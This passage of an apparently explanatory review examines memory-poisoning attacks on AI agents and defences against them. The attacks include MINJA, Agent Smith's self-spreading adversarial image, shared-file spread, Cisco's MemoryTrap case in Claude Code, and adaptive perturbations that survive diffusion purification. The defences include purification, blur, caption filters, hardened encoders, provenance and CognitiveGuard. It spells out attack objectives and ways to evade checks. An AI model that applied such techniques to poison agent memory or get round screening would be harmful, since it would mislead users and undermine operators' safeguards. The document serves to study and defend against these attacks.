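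Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital, whose system might hold millions of records. Their experiment gives this only narrow support, because they tested one pair of patients and gave the attacker two to four questions, while Dong and colleagues used 15. Their agent also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, while Dong and colleagues mainly compared embeddings. The number of trials is unclear, since they report a result of 6.67%, and 6.67% of the 50 attack prompts they describe isn't a whole number.

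The number of records about the same subject probably affects attack success more than the total size of the memory bank. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but in the web shop it stayed between 96% and 99%. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from one patient to the next, so records about other patients can outrank the poisoned ones. In the web shop, even many records about lamps would hardly interfere with a question about a particular desk.

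The same would apply to images. An attacker promoting a piano stool might face only a dozen competing entries in a furniture shop's shared memory, far fewer than an attacker promoting a desk would.

Attackers can also make each other's attacks less effective. When the memory bank already contained poison aimed at a different victim, MINJA's success rate fell from 50% to 30% for one pair of patients and from 86.7% to 70% for one pair of drugs. So the companies that Microsoft found trying to plant recommendations might partly undermine one another if they all wrote to the same bank.

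### Images that pass from agent to agent

When each agent has its own memory bank, a poisoned image has to pass from one agent to another to reach other users. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with agents that keep albums of recent pictures and chat in pairs.

In each round, the simulation randomly pairs the agents and makes one of each pair the questioner. The questioner retrieves a picture from its album, asks about it and sends it to its partner, which adds it to its own album. Gu and colleagues optimised an image so that any agent holding it would retrieve it, whatever the topic, and then produce text the attacker had chosen. Each chat could therefore copy the image into another album without further action by the attacker.

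They describe the spread with an equation like those used for infectious diseases. Let $c_t$ be the share of agents that hold the image in round $t$, $\beta$ the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to a partner without it, and $\gamma$ the chance that an agent loses it during a round. Then

$$c_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,c_t + \frac{\beta\, c_t\,(1-c_t)}{2}$$

The first term counts the agents that keep the image. The second counts new holders, and the 2 is there because only half of the agents are answering in any round. While few agents hold the image, $1-c_t$ is close to 1, so the share is multiplied by about $1+\beta/2-\gamma$ each round. The image therefore dies out if

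$$\beta \le 2\gamma$$

and otherwise settles at a share of $1-2\gamma/\beta$.

With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, the share grows by about 30% a round at first and levels off at 75%. If agents lost the image half the time ($\gamma = 0.5$), the share would shrink by about 10% a round until the image disappeared.

The number of agents has little effect on how long an infection takes to spread, because early growth is exponential. Gu and colleagues calculate that infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, if every exchange succeeds and no agent recovers. That figure comes from an equation that treats time as continuous. In discrete rounds, the infected share grows by half each round, so a thousandfold increase takes about 17 rounds.

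#### What the simulation showed

The agents ran LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and retrieved images with CLIP. In a group of 256 with albums of ten pictures and a perturbation budget of 8/255, about 98% were producing the attacker's text by round 24. In the largest simulation, of a million agents, nearly all had produced it before round 32. To save computing time, the researchers started that run with copies of the image in 1,024 albums, although the paper is known for the claim that a single image can spread through the whole group. By the equation, starting from one album would take roughly 17 more rounds.

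Albums drop their oldest picture when they are full, so a smaller album loses the poisoned image sooner and has a higher $\gamma$. Limiting albums to two pictures slowed the spread but did not stop it. In round 16, 44% of the agents with two-picture albums were producing the attacker's text, compared with about 86% when albums held six or ten.

A typical memory bank keeps its images indefinitely, so the removal rate $\gamma$ is close to zero. The condition for the poison to die out then fails for any transmission rate $\beta$ above zero, unless somebody finds and deletes the copies. A low $\beta$ probably protects most assistants today. For example, a shopping assistant that never sends images to another assistant has a $\beta$ of zero, however long it keeps them.

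The attacker also had advantages that Qian's does not. Gu and colleagues optimised the image on the same models that the agents used, and drew on 512 sample records of the agents' chats. When half of the agents ran InstructBLIP, they optimised it on both models in the population. Their image also had a harder task than Qian's, since it had to come up in every conversation, not just those on one topic. The simulation does not show how well an image could spread among agents running models it was not optimised on.

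#### Spread through shared files

Later work studies assistants that have no direct contact with each other. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated user has an assistant with a private memory, and the users exchange reports and other files. One assistant reads a poisoned file and stores the attacker's instructions. When its user later asks for a new document, the assistant writes the instructions into it, and the next user's assistant reads them. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, the poison reached 60% to 80% of the assistants in the larger simulations and passed through up to eight hand-offs.

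This attack uses text, and its main version depends on a web service that the attacker runs. The infected assistant sends each new document to the service, which restores the original instructions. Blocking connections to unknown services would stop this version. Without the service, assistants must carry the instructions themselves and tend to shorten or reword them, so the attack weakens with each hand-off.

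An image might not need such a service, because an assistant that copies an image file into a new document can preserve every pixel, whereas text passes through a model that rewrites it. Compression could still damage the perturbation, though Gu and colleagues kept their image working through random resizing, flipping and JPEG compression by allowing larger changes to the pixels. It is unclear whether an assistant would include an old living-room photo in an unrelated report, and the study of shared files did not test images.

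### A case in a real product

Researchers at Cisco found a way to alter the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and called it MemoryTrap. When a user let the assistant install an untrusted software package, the package's code rewrote the assistant's memory files. The false instructions then applied to all of the user's projects, even after a restart. In a demonstration, the assistant advised its user to store a secret key in an unsafe place and gave no warning.

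Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with the Cisco researcher Idan Habler, presents the case as an example of how one poisoned item can spread across sessions, users and sub-agents (helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task). But Cisco's own account shows the poison spreading only across one user's projects and sessions, and lists spread to teammates as a possible consequence. Habler also says only that a poisoned item "might" reach another user's chat or a sub-agent.

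The case is therefore good evidence that poison can persist in a commercial product, but there is no documented second victim. The attack also began with code running on the user's own computer, which gives an attacker far more power than uploading a photo. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code so that it no longer loads users' memories into the system prompt, the instructions a model treats as most authoritative.

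### What decides how far poison travels

Developers usually have a good reason to pool memories. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), for example, describes ShareMem, a system that lets an agent use what it learned with one user to help another. ShareMem separates reusable experience from personal preferences, but this is hard to do with photos. A picture of a finished living room records one customer's taste, but a furniture shop might also treat it as an example of what goes well together, which is what an attacker would want.

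Write permissions can limit the damage without preventing the attack. In *AIM* (2026), all users' memories sit in one index, each marked public or private. Private entries are visible only to their owner, and only the user who created an entry may change or delete it. An attacker therefore can't tamper with the shopper's photo, but can still add a public one that any later search may return. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a stricter default in which every memory stays private until someone authorises sharing.

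A label on an entry helps only if the search filters by that label. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a shared memory service returned out-of-scope items in 43.9% of 164 test searches that should have returned none. The service also failed to return permitted items in 4 of 28 searches, so its filter was sometimes too strict as well. The leaked items were ordinary memories, but a poisoned item could reach other agents the same way.

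*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments from the MemLeak study in which searches of a pooled memory returned other users' entries. Splitting the store by user, filtering the search by owner or checking ownership after the search could each block this. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes the most thorough separation, giving every user a separate memory, context and record of tool use. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still take over a victim's account, but would have to do so for each victim.

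#### When a summary loses its source

Storing each user's memories separately doesn't protect other users if the system later combines those memories. Suppose a shop keeps customers' photos private but has a model write a weekly summary of popular styles for all its agents. A poisoned photo would stay in the attacker's own memory bank, but a sentence it prompted about the appeal of Brand X could reach everyone through the summary. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues for this reason that isolation has to cover retrieval, consolidation, publication and deletion as well as storage.

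Such a summary may also look more trustworthy than the photo did, because it comes from the shop's own system. Habler calls this "trust laundering", the mixing of untrusted material with trusted material until nobody can tell them apart. *MAP-Graph* (2026) addresses part of the problem by storing each entry's owner, its source and the earlier entries it derives from. After withdrawing a photo, the operator could follow these links to find the style summary and delete that too. A similarity score computed from the content alone can't show that an entry came from a withdrawn photo.

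### One pooled bank or many private ones

A viral image saved to private banks competes for retrieval only with each shopper's own memories, while a poisoned image in a pooled bank competes with everyone's pictures. In the earlier dilution example, an image needed a similarity of about 0.23 to reach the top five among 100 items and 0.31 among a million. A poisoned image that scores 0.28, perhaps because the attacker guessed the wrong encoder, would be retrieved from most small private banks but not from the large pooled one.

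For a given topic, the expected number of people affected is roughly

$$N_{pool} = U\, r_{pool}\, a, \qquad N_{priv} = U\, s\, r_{priv}\, a$$

where $U$ is the number of users who ask about the topic, $r$ the chance that the search returns the image, $a$ the chance that the image then changes the answer, and $s$ the share of users whose banks contain it. Take 100,000 shoppers who want a desk, and suppose that $a$ is 0.8. If 2% of them have saved the viral image and their agents retrieve it 90% of the time, it changes 1,440 answers. An image in the pooled bank would do as much harm if it came up for only 1.8% of the requests. At 5%, it would change 4,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that a pooled bank can be the greater danger even when the image seldom ranks high enough.

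The pooled bank also lets an attacker test his image. Like any other customer, he can ask the agent for a desk and see whether it recommends Brand X. If it doesn't, he can upload another version. With private banks, he can only test the image on his own agent and hope that other people's memories are similar.

He could also upload the same image many times. Copies have the same embedding, so if one ranks first, five could fill all five places and leave the model with no genuine photos. Removing duplicates would prevent this. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier text attack that needed hundreds of stored copies of the same material. But checking for identical files would miss versions that differ by a few pixels, and checking for similar embeddings might discard genuine photos of similar rooms. In private banks, removing duplicates does not stop a viral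 image, because each bank needs only one copy.

Retrieving more items would help the attacker in both cases. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of memory poisoning, found that storing and retrieving more material makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison. The hospital experiment is a small example of this added vulnerability. A shop that retrieved twenty photos instead of five might give better advice on furnishing a room, but an attacker's image ranked fifteenth would then reach the model.

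## Cleaning and screening images before they are stored

A hidden perturbation works only if the memory bank keeps the altered pixels mostly intact. An operator can therefore change every uploaded image slightly before storing it, or reject images that seem suspicious. A slight change would leave the shopper's living room recognizable but might remove the pattern that ties it to Brand X.

### Noise in, noise out

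Purification adds random noise to an image and then reconstructs the picture. It is the first stage of CognitiveGuard, the defence that Qian proposes against Visual Inception. The noising step is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the uploaded image and $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises, so a higher $t$ keeps less of the image. A diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, then removes the noise in small steps. Qian used Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ten steps.

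Suppose $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$ and colour values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 changes a value by about 0.06. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. But when an encoder combines many values, the perturbation's coordinated changes add up, while the random noise mostly cancels out. If an encoder were a weighted sum of 150,528 values with weights of equal size, the perturbation would shift the sum by about 73 times the standard deviation of the noise in that sum.

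Adding noise therefore may not be enough to hide the attack from the encoder. The reconstruction matters more, because the model has to redraw the fine detail that the noise obscured, and it draws what ordinary pictures usually contain. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) describes a trade-off in how much noise to add. With little noise, the model preserves the picture but may also preserve the perturbation. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but may turn the shopper's sofa into a different one.

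#### Choosing when to stop

Stopping when the cleaned image has nearly the same embedding as the upload is a simple way to limit the damage from cleaning, but it is the wrong test for a poisoned image. The upload's embedding already lies near "Brand X furniture", so a reconstruction that still carries the perturbation would pass and one that has lost it would fail.

Qian's rule compares the reconstruction with harmless images instead:

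$$t^* = \min\Big\{t:\ \lVert E(\hat x_0^{(t)})-\mu_{ben}\rVert<\tau_{ref}\ \text{ and }\ \sigma_{pur}^{(t)}<\sigma_{thr}\Big\}$$

Here $\hat x_0^{(t)}$ is the reconstruction, $E$ is the encoder, and $\mu_{ben}$ is the average embedding of benign images in the user's memory, apparently the oldest uploads. The second condition requires several purification runs to give similar embeddings, measured by their variance $\sigma_{pur}$. The two thresholds are $\tau_{ref}$ and $\sigma_{thr}$. New users have too few images for an average, so the system uses one computed from public images of the same category.

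This avoids using the poisoned image as its own standard, but an average is a crude description of someone's photos. If the shopper has uploaded only photos of rooms, her first photo of a dog will be far from the average even if it is clean. A living-room photo that imitates Brand X furniture may be close to the average from the start, so the rule could stop before the noise has had much effect. The reference images also have to be clean, which an operator can't assume if an attacker had access early on.

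Qian's results may not come from this rule. The list of settings gives a threshold of 0.15 for "embedding stability", which belongs to the simple rule, but no values for $\tau_{ref}$ or $\sigma_{thr}$. The main results table also labels the purification row "DiffPure", the name of an older method that CognitiveGuard builds on.

#### What purification achieved

With LLaMA-3.2-Vision-90B as the agent's model, purification alone lowered the memory-attributed success rate (ASR-M) from 82.3% to 45.2%. It ran once per image, at upload, and took 0.3 seconds. Halving the attacker's perturbation budget instead lowered ASR-M only to 61.2%. A stricter purification threshold raised the average number of steps to 15.2 and the time to 0.45 seconds, but lowered ASR-M only to 41.8%.

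Cleaning images at upload does not affect those already in the bank. An operator could run the purifier on those too. At 0.3 seconds per image, a million images would take one machine about 83 hours.

Detectors that look for unusual images did worse than cleaning. Qian tested three of them, and they left ASR-M at 62.8% to 71.2%. Their false-positive rates were 4.2% to 7.3%, so a shop receiving 10,000 harmless photos a day would wrongly flag hundreds. Qian attributes the weak detection to the poisoned images looking natural in embedding space. This is plausible, since the attack gives a living-room photo the embedding of ordinary furniture, which would not be unusual in a furniture shop.

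### Blur and compression

Much simpler treatments also weaken some attacks. Bouzidi and colleagues tested Lucid's new-topic attack against a Gaussian blur with a radius of 4 and against JPEG compression at a quality setting of 25, which discards a lot of fine detail. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions. The same test included three filters, which the next part explains. The table shows the attack's success rate on each memory system.

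| Defence | AUGUSTUS | MuRAG | NGMemory | UniversalRAG | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 35.9% |
| Blur | 18.8% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| JPEG compression | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Language-model judge | 31.2% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 35.9% |
| Drift filter | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 18.8% | 32.8% |
| Similarity filter at retrieval | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% |

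The success rates are consistent with 16 questions per system. If so, the attack succeeded in 23 of 64 trials without a defence, 10 with blur and 12 with JPEG compression. Both treatments fairly clearly helped, but a difference of two trials is too small to favour blur over compression.

It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the blur, because in each treatment the system degraded the image and then had a model write a new caption for it. If the undefended runs contained the planted captions that the paper's appendix seems to describe, writing new ones would have removed the false text even without any blur. Recaptioning the adversarial image without blurring it would separate the two effects.

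The remaining 15.6% is also hard to interpret because there is again no success rate for unaltered photos. Some of the ten successes may be mistakes GPT-4o-mini would have made anyway.

Blur removes fine patterns but leaves broad ones, so an attacker who expects it can spread the perturbation over larger areas. Bouzidi and colleagues warn that newer, stealthier attacks may survive both treatments. The image in the Agent Smith simulation survived JPEG compression. An operator also has to treat every photo, since nobody knows which ones are poisoned, and a strong blur can make small print on a label unreadable.

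#### Found through its words

Blurring or compressing the images hardly affected retrieval. Averaged over the four systems, the search returned the planted entry for 92.2% of questions without a defence, 93.8% with blur and 90.6% with compression.

The stored text can still cause the entry to be retrieved. Suppose, for illustration, that text and image each supply half of an entry's score. If the user's message about her allergies has a similarity of 0.60 to a later question about allergies, and the altered photo has a similarity of 0.30, the entry scores 0.45. Blurring that cuts the photo's similarity to 0.15 lowers the entry's score to 0.375, which still keeps it in the results if the third-best competitor scores 0.35. The model then receives a photo it can recognise as pasta, which is what the user needs.

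High retrieval after cleaning therefore doesn't indicate that the cleaning failed. The two measures should be more closely linked in a bank that indexes only images, as Qian's appears to, because nothing else would cause a photo to be retrieved once it loses its false embedding.

### Checking the caption

Some memory systems store a written description of each image, and reading text takes less computation than analysing pixels. Two of the filters in the table check these descriptions. In the first, a language model judges each description before the system saves it. This filter changed none of the four success rates.

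The judge couldn't detect the error from the caption alone, because "A colourful bowl of fresh fruit" is a fluent description of an ordinary dish, but the photo shows pasta with Parmesan. Giving the judge the photo wouldn't necessarily help, because the perturbation may mislead it in the same way as the model that wrote the caption. A better check might be to caption both the original upload and a blurred copy, then compare the captions. If the first mentions fruit and the second mentions pasta, the image has probably been altered. An attacker who knew about the check could try to make both captions mention fruit, but that is harder.

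The second filter measures drift using TF-IDF, which compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. It rejects captions whose similarity falls below 0.20. The filter blocked 17 of 20 false captions but protected only UniversalRAG, where retrieval of the planted entry fell from 93.8% to 18.8%. On NGMemory, retrieval fell from 100% to 68.8%, but the attack's success rate stayed at 37.5%. On AUGUSTUS and MuRAG, the attack's success rate rose by one question in sixteen, probably by chance.

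Bouzidi and colleagues explain that the search could still find the entry from the rest of the stored turn. They attribute this to graph-based systems, but MuRAG, a flat list, fared no better. Blocking a caption also leaves the altered photo in place, so a model that retrieves the entry can still misread the picture. To protect these systems, the filter would have to quarantine the whole turn. That would make each false alarm more harmful, and a filter that rejects unfamiliar words might reject the first photo of a user's new dog.

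The last filter in the table acts later, when the system searches its memory, and drops entries with a similarity below 0.10. It lowered the attack's mean success rate by less than five percentage points and made ordinary answers worse. Poisoned entries are retrieved because they match the question well, so a minimum similarity mostly removes other entries.

Bouzidi and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions from their experiments about when a defence must act. In the main text, they say it must work on the image before the system captions it. In one appendix, they say it must act at retrieval or when the model answers, and in another they say it must act before storage. They base the claim about retrieval and answering on the finding that all the systems accepted every planted entry. That finding shows only that these systems did no screening, and the paper's own results for blur suggest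 that screening images can help.

### When the attacker knows about the purifier

The tests so far used images that the attacker had optimised without considering the defence. An adaptive attack includes the defence in the optimisation. Against a purified memory bank, the attacker could look for a perturbation $\delta$ that works after cleaning:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(P_n(x+\delta)),\,E(Q)\big)$$

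Here $P_n$ is the purifier with its $n$-th random draw of noise, and $Q$ is the expected request. The attacker averages over $N$ draws to find a change that works for most of them, so they don't have to predict the noise. This requires the purifier or a similar one, but anyone can download Stable Diffusion 2.1.

This objective adapts an approach already used against image classifiers. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that such an attack changes what the purifier does. Because the diffusion model is a neural network that responds to its input, an attacker can find an image that leads it to draw the misleading features during reconstruction. Purification is supposed to prevent this by producing a natural picture from any input. In the shopper's case, the purifier itself would add the traces of Brand X.

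Earlier tests had made purifiers look strong, partly because of calculation errors, according to Kassis and colleagues. Working out how a pixel affects the final picture means tracing the calculation back through every denoising step. This takes so much memory that programs recompute the steps as they go. Some programs used slightly different noise levels when recomputing, so the attack changed the image in the wrong direction. *ADBM* (2024), which introduces another purifier, also found the existing adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient.

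The other reason was that researchers purified each attack image only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, because purification adds new random noise each time. If an attack survives purification 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time. This matters for a memory bank because uploads accumulate, and the harmless images don't offset one that still carries the attack.

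Kassis and colleagues found that robustness, the share of images that withstood the attack, fell below 17.19% with corrected gradients and repeated purification. Classifying many cleaned copies and taking the most common label helped somewhat. They then used low-frequency perturbations, which change neighbouring pixels together, and robustness fell to about 0% even with this majority vote. Such broad changes would probably also survive a blur. But this attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so it isn't directly comparable to an attack with a per-pixel budget of 8/255.

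Some newer purifiers have resisted this attack. Wesego and Rooshenas tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photos in ten classes. A classifier labeled 0.0% of the images correctly after DiffPure-style purification, and 90.1% after purification with their own method, TARO, combined with a model of what adversarial noise looks like.

TARO adjusts the image in many small steps. At each one, the diffusion model cleans a lightly noised copy, giving $u_f$, and a heavily noised copy, giving $u_c$. TARO then moves the image towards

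$$u_\gamma = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$$

The heavily noised copy supplies a rough picture with little of the perturbation left, and the difference between the two copies restores detail, with the constant $\gamma$ controlling how much. In a separate test with a budget of 8/255, a version of TARO without the noise model kept 87% of images correctly classified at $\gamma = 1.5$ but only 56% at $\gamma = 3$, where restoring more detail seems to have restored the perturbation too.

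The 90.1% comes from 64 images, and the only other purifier that withstood attack, at 85.4%, is also by Wesego and Rooshenas. Both use a noise model trained on examples of attacks, so a new kind of attack might succeed more often. Without that model, the two-copy version of TARO kept 88% of images correctly classified when the attacker approximated the gradient, and 71% under a different attack that traced the whole cleaning process. Some earlier purifiers looked robust until someone improved the attack, so independent tests are needed.

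None of these experiments involved a memory bank. Fooling a classifier is easier in one respect, because any wrong label counts, whereas a poisoned photo has to be retrieved for a particular topic and then support a particular product. Qian used ideas from DiffBreak in an adaptive attack, but only against the complete CognitiveGuard, whose second stage checks how a memory affects the answer. There is no figure for purification alone against an attacker who expects it, and 45.2% is probably too low for that case.

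### Encoders trained to resist

A developer can also leave the image alone and change the encoder that indexes it. Adversarial training shows a network perturbed images and teaches it to treat them like the originals. For an image encoder, one version of the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert E_\theta(x+\delta)-E_0(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

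The inner part searches for the perturbation that moves the embedding farthest, and the outer part adjusts the encoder's weights $\theta$ to reduce that movement. Keeping the new embeddings close to those of the original encoder, $E_0$, helps text queries still retrieve the right images.

The only published result for a memory bank appears to be Qian's (2026). Adversarial training of the retriever left an ASR-M of 52.1% with LLaMA-3.2-Vision-90B and added 0.05 seconds to each request. The paper doesn't describe the training or specify whether the attacker optimised the images against the hardened encoder. If the attacker used ordinary CLIP, the result is unimpressive, because switching to an unhardened DINOv2 reportedly left about the same rate.

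On these figures, purification is slightly better than a hardened encoder, but the hardened encoder might do better against an adaptive attacker. In Wesego and Rooshenas's tests on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, three adversarially trained classifiers from 2020 to 2022 still classified 65% to 66% of images correctly, compared with 51% for DiffPure. Hardening lowered accuracy on ordinary images to about 88%, compared with 95% for an undefended classifier. Hardened classifiers may also be weaker against kinds of perturbation that their training didn't include.

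Purifying images before they are stored gives every later component the cleaned picture, whereas hardening the retriever protects only the search. The model that writes the answer processes images in its own way, so a legitimately retrieved photo could still mislead it.

### Pictures that are openly false

Purifiers, blur and hardened encoders are all meant to recover what a person would see in a picture, so they offer no protection when the visible content has been falsified. A perfect purifier would keep the sword in Saint Paul's hand in the edited portrait from Vis-Poison, and a hardened encoder would correctly index it as a sword. Heavy blurring might hide a small edit, such as an extra toe on a rooster, but it would hide the true detail just as well.

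### Who supplied the picture

Source tracking records where each memory came from, so in principle it could work against both hidden and visible falsehoods. In Qian's test, it lowered ASR-M only from 82.3% to 79.8%.

For each image, the version Qian tested stored the upload time, a scrambled form of the sender's network address and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. At retrieval, it only checked the hash and flagged senders whose upload patterns seemed risky. A poisoned living-room photo passes the hash check because nobody has edited the file since its upload, and the attacker avoids being flagged if they behave like other customers.

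Qian concludes that provenance fails because the attack manipulates an image's meaning and leaves the file's integrity intact. That is right about integrity checks, but an operator can also use provenance records to restrict whose images may influence whose answers. The tested version had no such rule, so one customer's photo could still be used in advice to another. The experiments didn't include attacks between users, so they couldn't have shown the benefit of a restriction.

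A fair test would put many simulated customers on one pooled bank and give the attacker several accounts with normal upload patterns. It would compare the recommendations other customers receive when the search covers every photo with those they receive when it covers only their own photos and the shop's. It would also need a run with unaltered versions of the attacker's photos, to show how often customers would choose Brand X anyway. If the restriction works, it removes direct influence between customers by design, so the test would be more informative about how much the advice worsens without other people's rooms to learn from, and whether poisoned content still reaches customers through shared summaries.

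The test should also cover other routes into memory, because the account that stored a picture may not belong to the person who made it. If the shopper saves an altered picture from a web page, a simple record lists her as the source. The system would have to record the page too, and treat the picture as a stranger's. If a photo is altered at an image host, even a hash could help, provided that the shopper's phone computed it before the photo left the device. The hash in Qian's test is computed at upload, so it would not reveal earlier changes.

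## Checking what a memory does to the answer

Purification and source tracking examine a picture and its origin. An operator can also wait until the agent retrieves the picture, then check whether it changes the advice. The second stage of Qian's CognitiveGuard does this with a removal test on live requests.

### Running the agent without one memory

Suppose a search for a desk returns five memories, one of them the poisoned living-room photo. The agent writes a plan with all five available. CognitiveGuard then runs the agent five more times, leaving a different memory out of the bank each time. For each memory $m$ it computes a reasoning divergence score (RDS):

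$$\mathrm{RDS}(m) = 1 - \cos\big(\mathrm{SB}(P_{org}),\ \mathrm{SB}(P_{ctr})\big), \qquad P_{org} = \mathrm{Agent}(Q,\mathcal{M}),\quad P_{ctr} = \mathrm{Agent}(Q,\mathcal{M}\setminus\{m\})$$

$P_{org}$ is the plan for request $Q$ with the whole bank $\mathcal{M}$, and $P_{ctr}$ is the plan without $m$. SB stands for Sentence-BERT, a network that turns text into embeddings. The score is near 0 when the two plans have nearly the same meaning and near 1 when their meanings have little in common. A score above 0.7 marks the memory as suspicious.

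That threshold requires a large change, because the two plans must have a similarity below 0.3. With invented numbers, a plan to match the shopper's living room with Brand X furniture might have a similarity of 0.25 to a plan to compare compact desks by price. The score would be 0.75, and the test would flag the photo. But if both plans compare three white desks and only the brand differs, the similarity might be 0.8 and the score 0.2. An attacker who wants to swap one brand for another could therefore pass the test.

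Chance also affects the score, since the agent can write different plans from the same memories. Repeating both runs several times would show how much of the difference comes from the photo, but the method Qian describes runs the agent once without each memory. The paper's settings also list GPT-4 for this step, although the main agent runs LLaMA-3.2-Vision-90B. If GPT-4 wrote the second plan, some of the difference would come from the change of model.

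#### The relevance judge

A language model also rates how relevant each memory is to the request, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (highly relevant). It does this three times and the majority decides. A rating of 1 or 2 counts against the memory.

The paper seems to say that either a high divergence or a low rating is enough to flag a memory, but its false-positive rates don't fit that rule. With the divergence threshold raised to 0.9 and the judge unchanged, the rate was 0.9%, so under that rule the judge alone could flag at most 0.9% of harmless cases. With the divergence threshold at 0.7 and only a rating of 1 counting as low, the rate was 1.4%, so the removal test alone could flag at most 1.4%. Together they could flag at most 2.3%, but the default settings flagged 3.2%.

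The figures fit a rule that requires both signs. If the rule does require both, the removal test alone would flag at least 7.8% of harmless cases, the rate when the judge also counted a rating of 3 as low. The judge would be preventing more than half of the removal test's false alarms.

### What the complete defence achieved

Qian reports these results against the ordinary attack, using LLaMA-3.2-Vision-90B as the agent's model. ASR-M counts hits traced to the poisoned memory, and GHR counts all hits.

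| Defence | ASR-M | GHR | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 85.1% | None |
| Purification alone | 45.2% | 48.7% | None (0.3 seconds at upload) |
| CognitiveGuard | 8.3% | 9.7% | 6.5 seconds, or 1.8 in parallel |
| CognitiveGuard, lite version | 12.1% | 13.8% | 1.5 seconds |

The defence worked nearly as well with other models. ASR-M was 9.1% with GPT-4V, 10.2% with Qwen-VL-Max and 11.5% with Claude-3.5-Sonnet.

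Qian says the second stage provides "clear mitigation" but gives no figure for it alone. Based on the table, if purification works as well within the complete system as it does alone, the second stage stops about 82% of the attacks that get past purification, since 8.3 is about 18% of 45.2.

Qian also says the defence doesn't make recommendations worse, but there is little evidence for this because the evaluation doesn't measure how well the recommended products suited the shopper. The gap between GHR and ASR-M falls from 2.8 points without a defence to 1.4 with CognitiveGuard. This could mean the defence also blocks some recommendations that the target product deserved, but the variation between runs is about as large as the change.

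#### Six runs for one answer

For five memories, the system has to run the agent six times and call the judge 15 times. Running these in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the computation. Each memory takes about 1.3 seconds to check, so checking 20 retrieved photos one at a time would take about 26 seconds.

The lite version saves time by using an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model and checking three memories. Another option is to reserve the full check for requests where a mistake would be serious, which Qian's settings define as those involving products above $100 or anything in health or finance. A seller who knew the rule could avoid the full check by promoting a product priced below the threshold, such as a $95 desk.

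#### Choosing the threshold

A lower divergence threshold stops more attacks but flags more harmless cases:

| Threshold | ASR-M | False-positive rate | F1 | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 12.4% | 0.72 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 6.8% | 7.2% | 0.81 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 8.3% | 3.2% | 0.86 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 15.4% | 1.8% | 0.83 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 28.5% | 0.9% | 0.74 | 62% |

F1 here combines the share of poisoned cases that the defence catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The paper doesn't report the detection rate itself, but the other columns imply one. With a detection rate $d$, a false-positive rate $f$ and $k$ harmless cases for every poisoned one,

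$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{d + 1 + kf}$$

The last column of the table assumes $k = 6$. A $k$ much below 5 would mean that a threshold of 0.5 caught fewer attacks than one of 0.6, which is impossible, and a $k$ much above 6 would put the detection rate over 100%. If all the figures come from the same test cases, about one in seven was poisoned, and the default threshold caught about 90% of the poisoned cases.

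The best threshold also depends on the subject. Qian calibrated the threshold on 200 human-labelled examples and tuned the defence for online shopping. On healthcare requests, ASR-M rose to 18.5% and the false-positive rate to 8.2%. Recalibrating brought them down to 9.7% and 3.5%, so an operator would need labelled examples for each new use.

### Memories that ought to change the plan

The removal test measures how much a memory changes the agent's answer. A large change alone is weak evidence of an attack, because users want their memories to affect the advice they get, and genuine constraints can affect it a great deal. Suppose the shopper once told the agent that she could spend at most $200. If that memory were removed, the agent might plan a whole matching office suite instead of looking at cheap desks. A dairy allergy would change a meal plan just as much.

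The relevance judge is a partial solution if the defence requires both signs. A budget is relevant to buying a desk, so the judge should rate it 5 and the agent should keep it. Less obvious cases are riskier. If the shopper mentioned her allergy while discussing restaurants and now asks for a gift box for a family party, the judge might consider the old remark marginal. Someone could become ill if the agent then left it out, whereas omitting a preference for oak would do little harm. This is why the doubled false-positive rate in healthcare is worrying.

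The judge also rates whether a memory is relevant, not whether it is true. In the Lucid attack by Bouzidi and colleagues, an allergic user asks whether the dish in her photo was safe, and the agent retrieves an altered photo of that dish, which is highly relevant to her question. Removing the photo would probably change the answer from "yes" to "I don't know", but so would removing an unaltered photo. A defence that flags a memory only when it has low relevance and also changes the answer would miss the altered photo.

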